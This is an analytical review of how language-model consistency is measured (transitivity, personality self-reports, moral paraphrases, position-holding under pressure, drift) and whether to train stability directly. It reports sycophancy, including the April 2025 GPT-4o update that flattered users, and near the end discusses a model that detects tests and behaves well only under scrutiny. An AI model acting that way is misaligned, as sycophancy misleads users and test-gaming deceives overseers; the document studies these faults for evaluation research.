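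These are some of the results for judging which of two summaries was more coherent, with $K=5$. The models have all been superseded.

| Model | Transitivity, direct answer | Transitivity, after reasoning | Same winner after swapping, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| Deepseek-chat-v2 | 93.1% | 79.4% | 72.8% |

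Asking the models to reason before choosing made their choices less transitive. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may apply different standards to different pairs when they reason. A model might prefer A to B because A is clearer, B to C because B is more complete, and C to A because C is shorter. These preferences form a cycle, so they give no ranking. Random variation can also produce a cycle if the items are nearly equal, so the tester should repeat each comparison before treating the cycle as a settled preference.

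The models that were more transitive also gave the same judgments more often across ten repeated runs, which fits the idea that noise causes some of the cycles. Agreement with human judges correlated more strongly with picking the same winner after the order was swapped. When Liu and colleagues reworded the instructions in ten ways, a model generally agreed more with people under the wordings where order affected it less.

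A model can also score high on transitivity without comparing the items. If the tester numbers the items and always shows the lower-numbered one first, a model that always picks the first item will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3, and will score 100%. Swapping the items reveals this bias, because the model's choice will change every time. Mistral-7B had one of the highest transitivity scores for direct answers, but it picked the same item after a swap only 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Testers who report transitivity should therefore show each pair in both orders and report how often the model picks the same item.

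## Measuring the stability of traits, values and positions

Preferences between summaries are a small part of what people expect to stay steady in a model. Users and developers also describe models as cautious, agreeable or principled, and these descriptions are useful only if they hold across situations. Testers can check this by comparing a model's description of itself with its behaviour, its judgements on one moral case with its judgements on others that are alike in the ways that matter, and its position early in a conversation with its position later on.

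### Self-description and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods). The Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control in pursuit of goals. The models had to respond to each statement in the questionnaires with a single number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

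The first experiment compared six small base models with the versions their developers had trained as assistants. Each model answered each item 27 times, with three runs for every combination of three temperatures and three system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message). The assistants' answers scored higher on openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, than the base models' answers did. They also varied significantly less on every trait except agreeableness. The size of the drop is unclear, because the paper gives 40% to 45% in the text and 60% to 66% in a figure. Some of the drop may be unrelated to personality, since a base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may produce a digit almost at random.

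The second experiment measured behaviour in the six small assistant models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. The researchers used earlier studies of people to predict how each trait should affect each of five measures.

| Measure | What the model did | One of the links expected from people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where a bad card costs points and ends the game | Extraverts take more risks |
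| Stereotyping | Assigned words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Open people stereotype less |
| Overconfidence | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 | Conscientious people are less overconfident |
| Inconsistent confidence | Rated its confidence in the same answer again | Neurotic people are less consistent |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after the user took the opposite side | Agreeable people conform more |

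Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a measure were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, 64% ran in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

These regressions could have missed a real connection. Each model's regression compared repeated runs of that model, whereas studies of people compare different people. If a model were always cautious and always described itself as cautious, its self-reports wouldn't vary, so a regression couldn't link them to its behaviour. Han and colleagues also pooled the models and again found few reliable links, but 12 models are a small sample for studying six traits.

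The third experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait deliberately. The researchers used three prompting methods to give the models an agreeable persona, then tried to tell from the answers whether the persona was present. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the method, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking. These results are the paper's best evidence that a model's self-description can change while its behaviour stays much the same.

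But the card task may be a poor measure of risk-taking. The prompt instructs the model to maximise its points, so the task can become an arithmetic problem with a correct answer. For example, if 31 cards each add 10 points and one subtracts 250, turning over six or seven cards gives the highest expected score. A model that works this out will choose that number regardless of the risk tolerance it reports.

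Han and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from behavioural feedback, but did not test it. Developers would reward a model for consistent performance on psychological tasks, such as staying honest under uncertainty or resisting pressure to conform, instead of for fluent text. This differs from rewarding a model when its self-description matches its behaviour, because a sycophantic model could earn that reward by accurately describing itself as sycophantic.

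### Do human questionnaires measure anything in a model?

Psychologists trust a personality questionnaire because people's scores stay fairly steady and help predict their behaviour. An assistant's scores can also be steady, but steadiness alone doesn't show that they measure a disposition. A person who rates the statement "I get nervous easily" can remember being nervous, while a model in a new conversation has no such memories. Its training text, however, probably includes many discussions of the questionnaire.

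Models also tend to choose socially desirable answers, according to earlier work that Han and colleagues cite. Among the assistants, self-regulation scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism, mostly as they do in people. The tendency towards desirable answers could explain this pattern, even though it looks like evidence of personality. If some runs give more socially desirable answers than others, those runs will score higher on all the desirable traits, including self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism.

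The questionnaires can still show whether a model describes itself consistently. To find out whether the description is accurate, a tester would do better to ask about the behaviour itself. For example, the tester could ask, "If a user disputed a correct sum without giving a reason, how often would you change your answer?", and then dispute 100 correct sums. If the model predicts 5% and changes 40 answers, its self-description is wrong, and the tester can establish this without a theory of personality.

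### Judgements on equivalent moral cases

Whether models should be morally consistent is disputed, but measuring their consistency first requires deciding which cases are equivalent. *SaGE* (2024) treats paraphrases of a question as equivalent. It took 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection, used a language model to write five paraphrases of each, and filtered these with an automatic quality score. Eleven models answered them. For each answer, a language model wrote a "rule of thumb", a short principle that the answer appeared to follow. The SaGE score combines the average similarity of the rules for one question with a measure of entropy, and a higher score means more consistency.

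The highest score was 0.681, which does not mean that 68% of the answers agreed. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4, though these models are now outdated. The rules of thumb can also hide a disagreement. For example, one reply might advise taking a job abroad and another staying near an ageing parent, yet both could produce the rule "you should weigh your family's needs against your own". The model that writes the rules receives only the question and the answer, so we can't tell from its rules whether the principle played any part in producing the answer.

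*Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026) allows more to change between equivalent cases. Its researchers wrote four scenarios:

- lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death;
- dividing a library budget between busy and small branches;
- funding either palliative care for 10 children or a clinic that would save 50 adults a year;
- dismissing an employee who has broken the rules repeatedly but is remorseful.

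For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts about duties, three about outcomes and three about character. Three models each answered all 36 prompts. The researchers paired replies that shared a model, a scenario and a school of thought, which gave 108 pairs. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the replies into logic, and the researchers then counted the pairs that conflicted.

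The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from only nine pairs, all about the dementia scenario in terms of duty, of which seven conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of the 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. The rate was 25% for duties, 19% for outcomes and 8% for character. The study used three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so these rates are a poor guide to the leading systems of 2026.

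Some of the prompts also concern opposite acts. One duty prompt describes lying to the mother as a breach of the duty to be truthful, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above her welfare. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", so a person with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. The researchers compared the reasoning instead of the yes-or-no answers, so the two prompts don't automatically produce a conflict, but they do raise different considerations.

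One of the published conflicts doesn't look like a contradiction. In one of Llama's replies about the mother, the right choice depended on motivations and consequences, and in the other it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. These statements can both be true, but the researchers counted the pair as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the 19 conflicts can't be compared with how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. A stricter test would ask about the same act each time, repeat every prompt, and compare the verdicts before the reasons.

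### Holding a position under pressure

*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model keeps its position in a conversation, using a benchmark of 700 multiple-choice questions with known answers. When a model answers correctly, the tester challenges it eight times without giving a reason. Of the eight messages available, some express doubt ("Are you sure?"), some claim authority or popular support ("Most people disagree with this"), and two suggest a wrong option. Depending on the experiment, the tester either repeats one message eight times or sends all eight in a random order.

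Their score, Position-Weighted Consistency (PWC), gives more weight to earlier replies. Let $s_i$ be 1 if a reply is correct and 0 if it isn't, starting with $s_0$ for the reply to the first challenge. Then

$$\text{PWC}=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}s_i\gamma^i$$

where $n$ is the number of challenges and $\gamma$ is between 0 and ½. The benchmark uses $\gamma=0.45$, so the first four replies have weights of 1, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09. With eight challenges, the maximum score is about 1.82.

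The table shows three conversations with four challenges each. All three start from a correct answer.

| Replies to the four challenges | Changes of answer | Accuracy | PWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right, right | 2 | 75% | 0.74 |
| Right, right, wrong, right | 2 | 75% | 1.54 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 1 | 25% | 1.00 |

The first two conversations contain the same number of changes and the same number of errors, but the second scores twice as high because its error comes later. The third scores higher than the first, although the model gives up the right answer at the second challenge and never returns to it. This happens because $\gamma$ is below ½, which makes each weight larger than the sum of all later weights. The first point at which two conversations differ therefore determines which scores higher. Li and colleagues say that PWC rewards a quick recovery, but it does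 so only when two conversations first go wrong at the same point. The score suits a user who acts on the reply to the first challenge. For a longer conversation, the tester should also report how often the model recovers.

Li and colleagues tested six models from 2024, and PWC ranged from 1.25 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 1.69 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85%, but a PWC of only 1.51. The researchers conclude that accuracy stays relatively stable when the tester repeats one message, yet Gemini's accuracy fell from 67% after the first challenge to 27% after the second.

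#### Results on newer models

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran the mixed-message version on nine reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The last two columns of this table are derived from their counts of how each conversation went.

| Model | PWC | Correct replies to challenges | Conversations with a change from right to wrong | Share of those that recovered |
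|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 | 1.797 | 97.1% | 14% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.795 | 98.5% | 5% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.780 | 98.9% | 6% | 73% |
| Grok-3 | 1.772 | 97.7% | 7% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.766 | 96.3% | 13% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.755 | 96.5% | 16% | 72% |
| Qwen-3 | 1.746 | 95.0% | 20% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.727 | 89.9% | 40% | 47% |
| Claude 4.5 | 1.675 | 86.3% | 52% | 50% |

In the conversations that didn't recover, the model either ended on a wrong answer or kept changing its answer. Grok-4.1 had the highest PWC even though it gave up a right answer in 14% of conversations, almost three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, at 94.9%, but gave up a right answer at least once in about half of its conversations. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine.

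Eight of the nine models, all but Claude 4.5, had a significantly higher PWC than GPT-4o. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes a model more robust. But the newer models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so a better test would compare one model with its reasoning on and off.

GPT-4o's average accuracy is 71.3% in the 2025 paper and 91.3% in the 2026 paper, but the difference doesn't mean that the model improved. The 2025 average appears to include the questions that GPT-4o initially got wrong, scored as wrong throughout, while the 2026 average leaves them out. GPT-4o initially got 78.1% of the questions right, and dividing 71.3% by 78.1% gives 91.3%. Li and colleagues' online leaderboard for the benchmark now uses the second method.

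The 2026 paper also attributes half of the failures to self-doubt and social conformity. These categories depend largely on which message the tester sent. They cover five of the eight messages, so they would account for many of the failures even if every message worked equally well. Failures per message were 169 for self-doubt, 155 for wrong suggestions, 139 for emotional or rude messages, and 112 for social conformity, which includes claims of expertise.

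### Yielding to pressure and correcting an error

The benchmark tracks only answers that start out right, and the suggested options are always wrong, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The recoveries in the table are returns to a right answer that the model gave up earlier in the same conversation. They don't show whether the model would accept a correction when its first answer was wrong.

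To measure that, the tester also has to challenge wrong answers, sometimes by suggesting the right one. The tester should report two rates: how often the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it switches from a wrong answer to the right one. The three imaginary models below each start with 80 right answers out of 100. The tester suggests a wrong option when the model is right and the right option when it is wrong.

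| Model | Changes from right to wrong | Changes from wrong to right | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts almost any suggestion | 90% | 90% | 26 |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Checks each suggestion | 10% | 70% | 86 |

The rate at which a model corrects its wrong answers when challenged is hard to interpret without the rate at which it abandons right ones, because a model that accepts almost any suggestion will correct the most errors. The gap between the two rates shows whether the model can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. If the tester says only "think again" after a four-option question, a model that abandons a wrong answer and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time, so the tester should compare the model's correction rate with one third.

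A challenge can itself be weak evidence of an error. Suppose a model's answers of a certain kind are right 90% of the time, and users challenge wrong answers three times as often as right ones. After a challenge, the probability that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.9\times1}{0.9\times1+0.1\times3}=0.75$$

A model challenged without a reason should become less confident but keep its answer. In the benchmark, the challenge carries no information, because the tester challenges every right answer in the same way. The tester could record the model's stated confidence as well as its answer, and check that the challenge changes the confidence more than it changes the answer.

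However, a model's confidence does not always predict whether it is right. In 2025, Li and colleagues inserted GPT-4o's confidence scores into the conversation, and its average accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.8%. The same method failed on the reasoning models in the 2026 study. Their confidence had almost no correlation (0.07) with whether they were right, and inserting random scores worked better than inserting the real ones.

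When a question has no agreed answer, as in the moral dilemmas that Han and colleagues used, the tester can't label a change as right or wrong but can still measure yielding by counting only the changes above the noise floor. To separate yielding from being persuaded, the tester can compare the model's responses to bare disagreement with its responses to disagreement that includes a good argument.

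### Drift over long conversations

A position can also drift without anyone challenging it. In the 2025 benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the right answer to 77% of all questions after the first challenge and 58% after the eighth, while GPT-4o went from 75% to 72%. The 2026 paper describes late or repeated changes of answer as "reasoning fatigue". But every turn in these conversations contains a challenge, so the decline could come from the pressure rather than the length of the conversation. A control conversation with eight neutral messages would separate the two effects.

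Eight turns is also a short conversation, and the benchmark tracks answers to factual questions, not traits. The Personality Illusion tested models with short, separate prompts, so it can't show drift either. But Han and colleagues note, citing work from 2024, that the effects of a persona often weaken over long interactions, and they want developers to test stability over time.

A tester can measure drift in a trait by saving a conversation at, say, turns 1, 20 and 100, and making many copies at each point. Each copy gets the same behavioural task, such as a moral dilemma followed by the user's disagreement. Using copies keeps the task out of the main conversation, where the model's earlier replies to it could influence later ones. The tester should also run neutral conversations of the same length, because 100 turns with an angry user may affect a model differently from 100 turns about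 gardening.

The comparison between wordings, $W-A$, can also measure drift, with the early and late points in place of the two wordings. Suppose a model keeps its position in 90% of copies at turn 1 and 70% at turn 100. Two copies from the same point behave alike 70% of the time on average, and two copies from different points do so 66% of the time. Copies from different points therefore disagree 34% of the time, of which 30 percentage points are noise and 4 are drift. The tester should report both the drift and the share of copies that abandon the position, because a drift of only 4 points here corresponds to a tripling of that share, from 10% to 30%.

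## Should stability be trained directly or left to ordinary alignment training?

Suppose a developer finds that the marks a model gives change with the filename, or that its answers change with the user's opinion. The developer can train the model directly by rewarding it for giving the same answer when only these details change, or can keep training for correct and helpful replies and expect consistent answers to follow. A more cautious developer might reward consistency only where the model's behaviour has already passed a check.

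### The argument for training it directly

Pres and colleagues want developers to reward matching answers, because ordinary objectives score one reply at a time. Their simplest remedy adds a term:

$$\max_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training objective and $\phi$ is their score for a group of answers, which is 0 if the answers keep a rule and −1 if they break it. The rule has weight $\lambda$, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. They keep $\mathcal{L}$ because a model rewarded only for stability could learn to give useless replies.

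A developer can train for consistency without writing a consistency rule into the training objective. They can sample replies to related prompts, keep the groups whose replies match, and fine-tune the model on those in the usual way. The fine-tuning scores each reply separately, but the developer chose the replies by comparing them. Pres and colleagues count this as optimising consistency too.

They mainly doubt that the examples in ordinary training can cover enough cases. A prompt that can contain or omit each of ten irrelevant details has 1,024 versions. Nobody will collect a good reply to every version of every question, but a developer can state in one line that all the versions should get the same answer. They also think developers have nearly used up the easily obtained text, while sycophancy, contradictory facts and sensitivity to wording remain common in models trained on it.

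Another advantage is that comparing two replies takes less work than writing a good one, and a language model can do much of the comparing. Pres and colleagues also suggest that one general method could replace a separate fix for each fault. Instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on written instructions paired with good replies, teaches models to follow kinds of instructions that were not in the training data. Training on some consistency rules might similarly teach a model to respect others. That would be a strong reason to prefer their approach, but their position paper does not test the idea.

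### The argument for leaving it to ordinary training

A developer who trains only for correct and helpful replies is relying on stability to follow. The best argument for this is that true answers can't contradict each other. If every reply is right, the replies also satisfy every valid rule about how they should relate, including rules nobody has thought of. Developers have to train for accuracy anyway, and if they stop there, they avoid the risk of training on a bad rule, such as the one that would penalise a model for rejecting two false claims about Japanese emperors.

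The argument relies on the limit that accuracy places on disagreement when a question has one right answer. If a model is right 90% of the time under each of two phrasings, its error rates add up to 20%, so the answers must agree at least 80% of the time. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\text{agreement}\ge a_1+a_2-1$$

At 60% accuracy under both phrasings, the guarantee falls to 20%. At 50% it disappears.

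The same reasoning works for $n$ phrasings. If the model answers each correctly with probability $a$, all its answers agree with probability at least $\max(0, 1-n(1-a))$.

| Accuracy under each phrasing | Guaranteed agreement, 2 phrasings | All 5 phrasings | All 10 phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

These are worst cases, in which the model never gets the same question wrong twice. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so their answers agree more often than this. But the table shows that accuracy has to be very high to guarantee much agreement among the answers given to a large group of users who each word a question differently.

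#### Questions with no single right answer

Suppose users ask what salary to request for a job, and any figure from £40,000 to £46,000 would be sensible. A model always suggests £45,000 to Daniel and £41,000 to Danielle. Every reply is acceptable, so the model scores 100% for both names and the formula would predict 100% agreement, but the answers never agree. The formula doesn't apply here because two different answers can both be acceptable.

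A developer could restore the guarantee by declaring one figure correct, but would have to do so for every job, and the choices would be arbitrary. The rule that Daniel and Danielle should get the same figure avoids this problem. Much of what people ask assistants for, including feedback, recommendations and personal advice, is like the salary question. For these requests, a supporter of ordinary training has to argue that good training makes a model fair and steady in general, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

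### The argument for using it selectively

Rewarding agreement makes a model's behaviour more uniform without making it better. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a useful way to see this, by dividing a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose an essay deserves a 6, and a model gives it 3, 5, 5 and 7 on four occasions. The average is 5, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is 2, so the mean squared error, which is the sum of the two, is 3.

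A reward for agreement alone could bring all four marks to 5, which would reduce the error from 3 to 1, all of it bias. But the reward would be just as high if all four marks became 3, which would raise the error to 9.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied consistency training to models with known faults, and some faults shrank while others grew. The danger is clear in methods that take a model's reply to a clean prompt, which is a request with no misleading cue, and train the model to give the same reply when a cue is present. The model learns to be honest in both cases if its reply to the clean prompt is honest, but learns to flatter in both if that reply is already flattering. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before training for consistency, and testing for faults again afterwards.

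Selective training takes more work than the direct approach, because somebody has to check the behaviour against an outside standard, but much less than labelling everything. If each of ten irrelevant details can be included in a prompt or left out, the developer needs to check the reply to one clean prompt instead of the replies to all 1,024 versions.

Pres and colleagues don't want perfect consistency, and they expect developers to combine the new reward with ordinary training or apply it afterwards. The remaining disagreement is over behaviour that nobody has checked. Africa and Mani's advice implies leaving that behaviour alone until someone has checked it, and I see no good objection to this where checking is practical.

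### What instruction tuning, scale and reasoning have done

If stability comes from ordinary training, models should become more stable as developers tune them, make them larger and teach them to reason. Fierro, Li and Søgaard compared older models before and after instruction tuning in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024). The table shows their results for T5-XL and its instruction-tuned version, FlanT5-XL. The spread covers three wordings of the instruction.

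| Measure | T5-XL | FlanT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 24.9% | 48.5% |
| Spread on MMLU | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Accuracy on ParaRel's fill-in-the-blank facts | 48.1% | 55.0% |
| Agreement between ParaRel paraphrases | 75.5% | 80.1% |
| Consistency under negation, as summarised | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Consistency under negation, average of the four tasks | 27.7% | 65.6% |

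The last two rows conflict. The paper's summary shows consistency under negation falling slightly, but its results for the separate tasks show a large improvement. The summary figures probably come from an arithmetic error, since subtracting 0.277 and 0.656 from 100 gives 99.7 and 99.3.

FlanT5-XL was also more accurate, so this pair can't show whether tuning improved stability other than by raising accuracy. T5-XL's score on MMLU, which has four options per question, was no better than guessing. The ten tuned versions of LLaMA-7B in the same study are more informative because their accuracy on ParaRel stayed within about 2 points of the original model's. Agreement between paraphrases rose by 1.9 to 2.9 points in six of them and changed by no more than 1.4 points in the other four, a difference Fierro and colleagues treat as noise. Tuning therefore seems to have made some models slightly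 more stable at roughly constant accuracy. However, Falcon-7B's agreement fell from 76.2% to 72.2% after tuning, and its accuracy also fell.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that instruction datasets help because they express the same task in many ways. If so, the result partly supports both sides. Nobody rewarded these models for agreement, but the data happened to contain the kind of variation that Pres and colleagues want developers to include deliberately.

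#### Larger models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions with random sampling turned off. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The third column compares the result under the original wording with the majority result across all wordings.

| Model | Right under the original wording | Original and majority results differ | At least two wordings conflict |
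|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7% | 17.7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 4.1% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 3.1% | 15% |

Stability improved with accuracy, as supporters of ordinary training would expect, but the models were also much more stable than their accuracy guaranteed. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 6.0% of the original questions and its majority answer was wrong on 6.4%, so its original and majority answers could have differed on up to 12.4% of questions. They differed on about a quarter of that. For the smallest Qwen model, the limit was 77%, and the answers again differed on about a quarter of that.

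However, progress slowed near the top of the range, and models that were right 94% of the time still gave conflicting results on about one question in six. Bad paraphrases may explain part of this. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. If 2% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, about 10% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check left their conclusions unchanged, but faulty paraphrases may still cause some of the remaining conflicts.

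Their results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, show that a model can be stable without being accurate. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.9% of the questions correctly, but its responses to paraphrases conflicted on only 4% of questions, because it nearly always declined to answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that highly consistent models were often inaccurate.

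*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), however, found that larger Qwen3 models were substantially more stable when ranking search results under ten wordings of the instruction. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's quality score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the wording. *RoParQ* (2025) also found that robustness usually grows with size, although gaps persist, and that training on paraphrases can make small models as robust as much larger ones.

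But *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found the opposite in models that score a robot's attempts at a task. Within a model family, the larger models' scores tended to depend more on how the instruction was worded. This is a specialised use, and a numerical score can shift more easily than the answer to a school mathematics problem. Accuracy also offers little protection against instability in this kind of output.

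#### Models that reason

Faghih and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models with and without long written reasoning. Reasoning improved both accuracy and stability on average, though considerable instability remained. In *ROBORMBENCH*, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests models on moral questions, some of which have no agreed answer. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict to both wordings of a scenario in at least nine cases out of ten, whether or not they reasoned first. The study also changed the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios. With reasoning on, the number of scenarios in which DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict changed fell from three to one, and GPT-5.5's fell from two to one. The other changes were no larger than one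 scenario, and ten scenarios per test are too few to distinguish a small improvement from chance. Overall, the results suggest that recent models can be fairly stable where the accuracy guarantee doesn't apply. However, a choice between two verdicts is an easy test because it can miss small shifts in a model's view.

### The GPT-4o update

Alignment training can also make a model less stable. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

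According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

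OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its offline test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to the process and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release.

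This case counts against the idea that more alignment training always brings more stability. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, and users can like replies that agree with them. But the case isn't clear evidence for training stability directly. By OpenAI's account, an ordinary reward had been restraining sycophancy until other rewards weakened its influence, and the immediate remedy was to restore a model trained in the ordinary way. The strongest lesson is that a test asking the same question with and without the user's opinion could have detected the change before release, however OpenAI then corrected it.

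### Objections to direct training

#### Writing the rules may be just as hard

Critics can say that training on relations only moves the difficulty. Developers no longer have to specify good behaviour for each prompt, but must instead specify which prompts are related and how the answers should compare. Pres and colleagues reply that this is easier, since the training only has to narrow down behaviour the model can already produce.

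The reply is convincing for simple rules, such as giving an essay the same mark whatever its filename. It is weaker for rules about contradictory claims or users with different values, where even carefully written formulas can penalise good answers. Judge models can also make mistakes, such as approving paraphrases that change the task, as one did in the robot study. A mistake of this kind in a test produces a misleading score that someone can correct later, but in training it teaches the model the wrong behaviour.

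#### Hand-built structure has often lost to scale

For years, researchers built known regularities into their models. For example, they can design an image-recognition network so that moving an object doesn't change how the network detects it. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have often brought limited gains compared with using larger general-purpose models and more data. A developer might therefore expect consistency rules to become obsolete too.

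They answer that their rules constrain a model's behaviour but not its architecture, so the model keeps the flexibility that made scaling work. This answers the objection about specially designed networks, but they also list data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples) among the methods that scale has often overtaken, and some of their own proposals are a form of it. The objection therefore still applies to faults that are already shrinking as models grow. It is weaker for the salary question, because there is no reason to expect a larger model to converge on one figure when every figure in the range earns the same reward.

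#### Consistency might encourage a self-model

Pres and colleagues also raise a more speculative worry about their own proposal, which is that it could lead a model to learn a stable representation of what it is and how it tends to act. A model can give matching answers to reworded trivia questions just by knowing the facts. To match its behaviour to its descriptions of itself across many topics and long periods, it could learn each description and each behaviour separately, but learning a single self-model would be more efficient. They say that consistency doesn't strictly require a self-model, but that having one becomes more attractive as the consistency rules become stronger and more general.

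A self-model could matter for safety because it helps a model work out its own situation. A model may learn from its training text that developers test AI systems before release. If it also recognises that it is such a system, it can infer that the current conversation might be a test. A model with harmful aims could then behave well whenever it expected scrutiny and pursue those aims at other times, and its behaviour would look consistent to anyone who saw only the tests.

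Pres and colleagues reply that a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee. Such a model might report a deceptive aim if it had one, and they cite one case in which a model reported its own misalignment. They add that deception becomes harder to sustain as the rules cover more situations. They still want developers to test consistency-trained models for deception, harmful intermediate goals, and awareness of being tested.

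This reply depends on the self-descriptions being honest, and Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty. A model that claims to be honest, and behaves honestly in every situation it recognises as training, would satisfy the rules. Adding more situations helps only if the model can't tell they are part of its training, and the objection is that a self-model would help it do so.

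There is little direct evidence either way. Africa and Mani worry that consistency training will reinforce coherent, goal-directed faults, and they expect deception to be one, but they didn't test deceptive models. In a synthetic experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI*, variance became the main source of error as models grew, which would make their failures look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. If the same is true of real systems, training away the variance might remove an accidental safeguard, but this is a guess. For now, the objection is a reason for caution with broad rules about a model's character, but it gives little reason to avoid training a model to ignore filenames.

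### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

Most of the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. A better experiment would train four copies of the same model.

| Copy | Training prompts | What the training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original wordings | Good replies |
| Ordinary with variants | Original wordings and variants | Good replies |
| Consistency | The same originals and variants | Good replies that also match |
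| Self-training | The same originals and variants | The copy's own replies, without selection |

The comparison between the second and third copies matters most, because they are trained on the same data. If the consistency copy were compared only with the first, any advantage might come from the extra prompts. The people writing the good replies for the second copy should work on each prompt separately, because deliberately giving every variant the same reply would train that copy for consistency through the data.

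The self-training copy controls for the effect of training a model on its own text. Africa and Mani trained models on their own most probable replies, without comparing or selecting any, and this reduced some faults about as much as the consistency methods did. Without such a control, a researcher could wrongly attribute this improvement to agreement between replies.

Consistency training generates and compares several replies for each question, so the ordinary copies should also get enough extra training to use the same amount of computation. Accuracy can't be set in advance, but researchers can save each copy at many points during training and compare versions with the same accuracy. A version that is right 92% of the time under each of two phrasings could give matching answers to them anywhere from 84% to 100% of the time, so two equally accurate versions could still differ in consistency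 by up to 16 percentage points.

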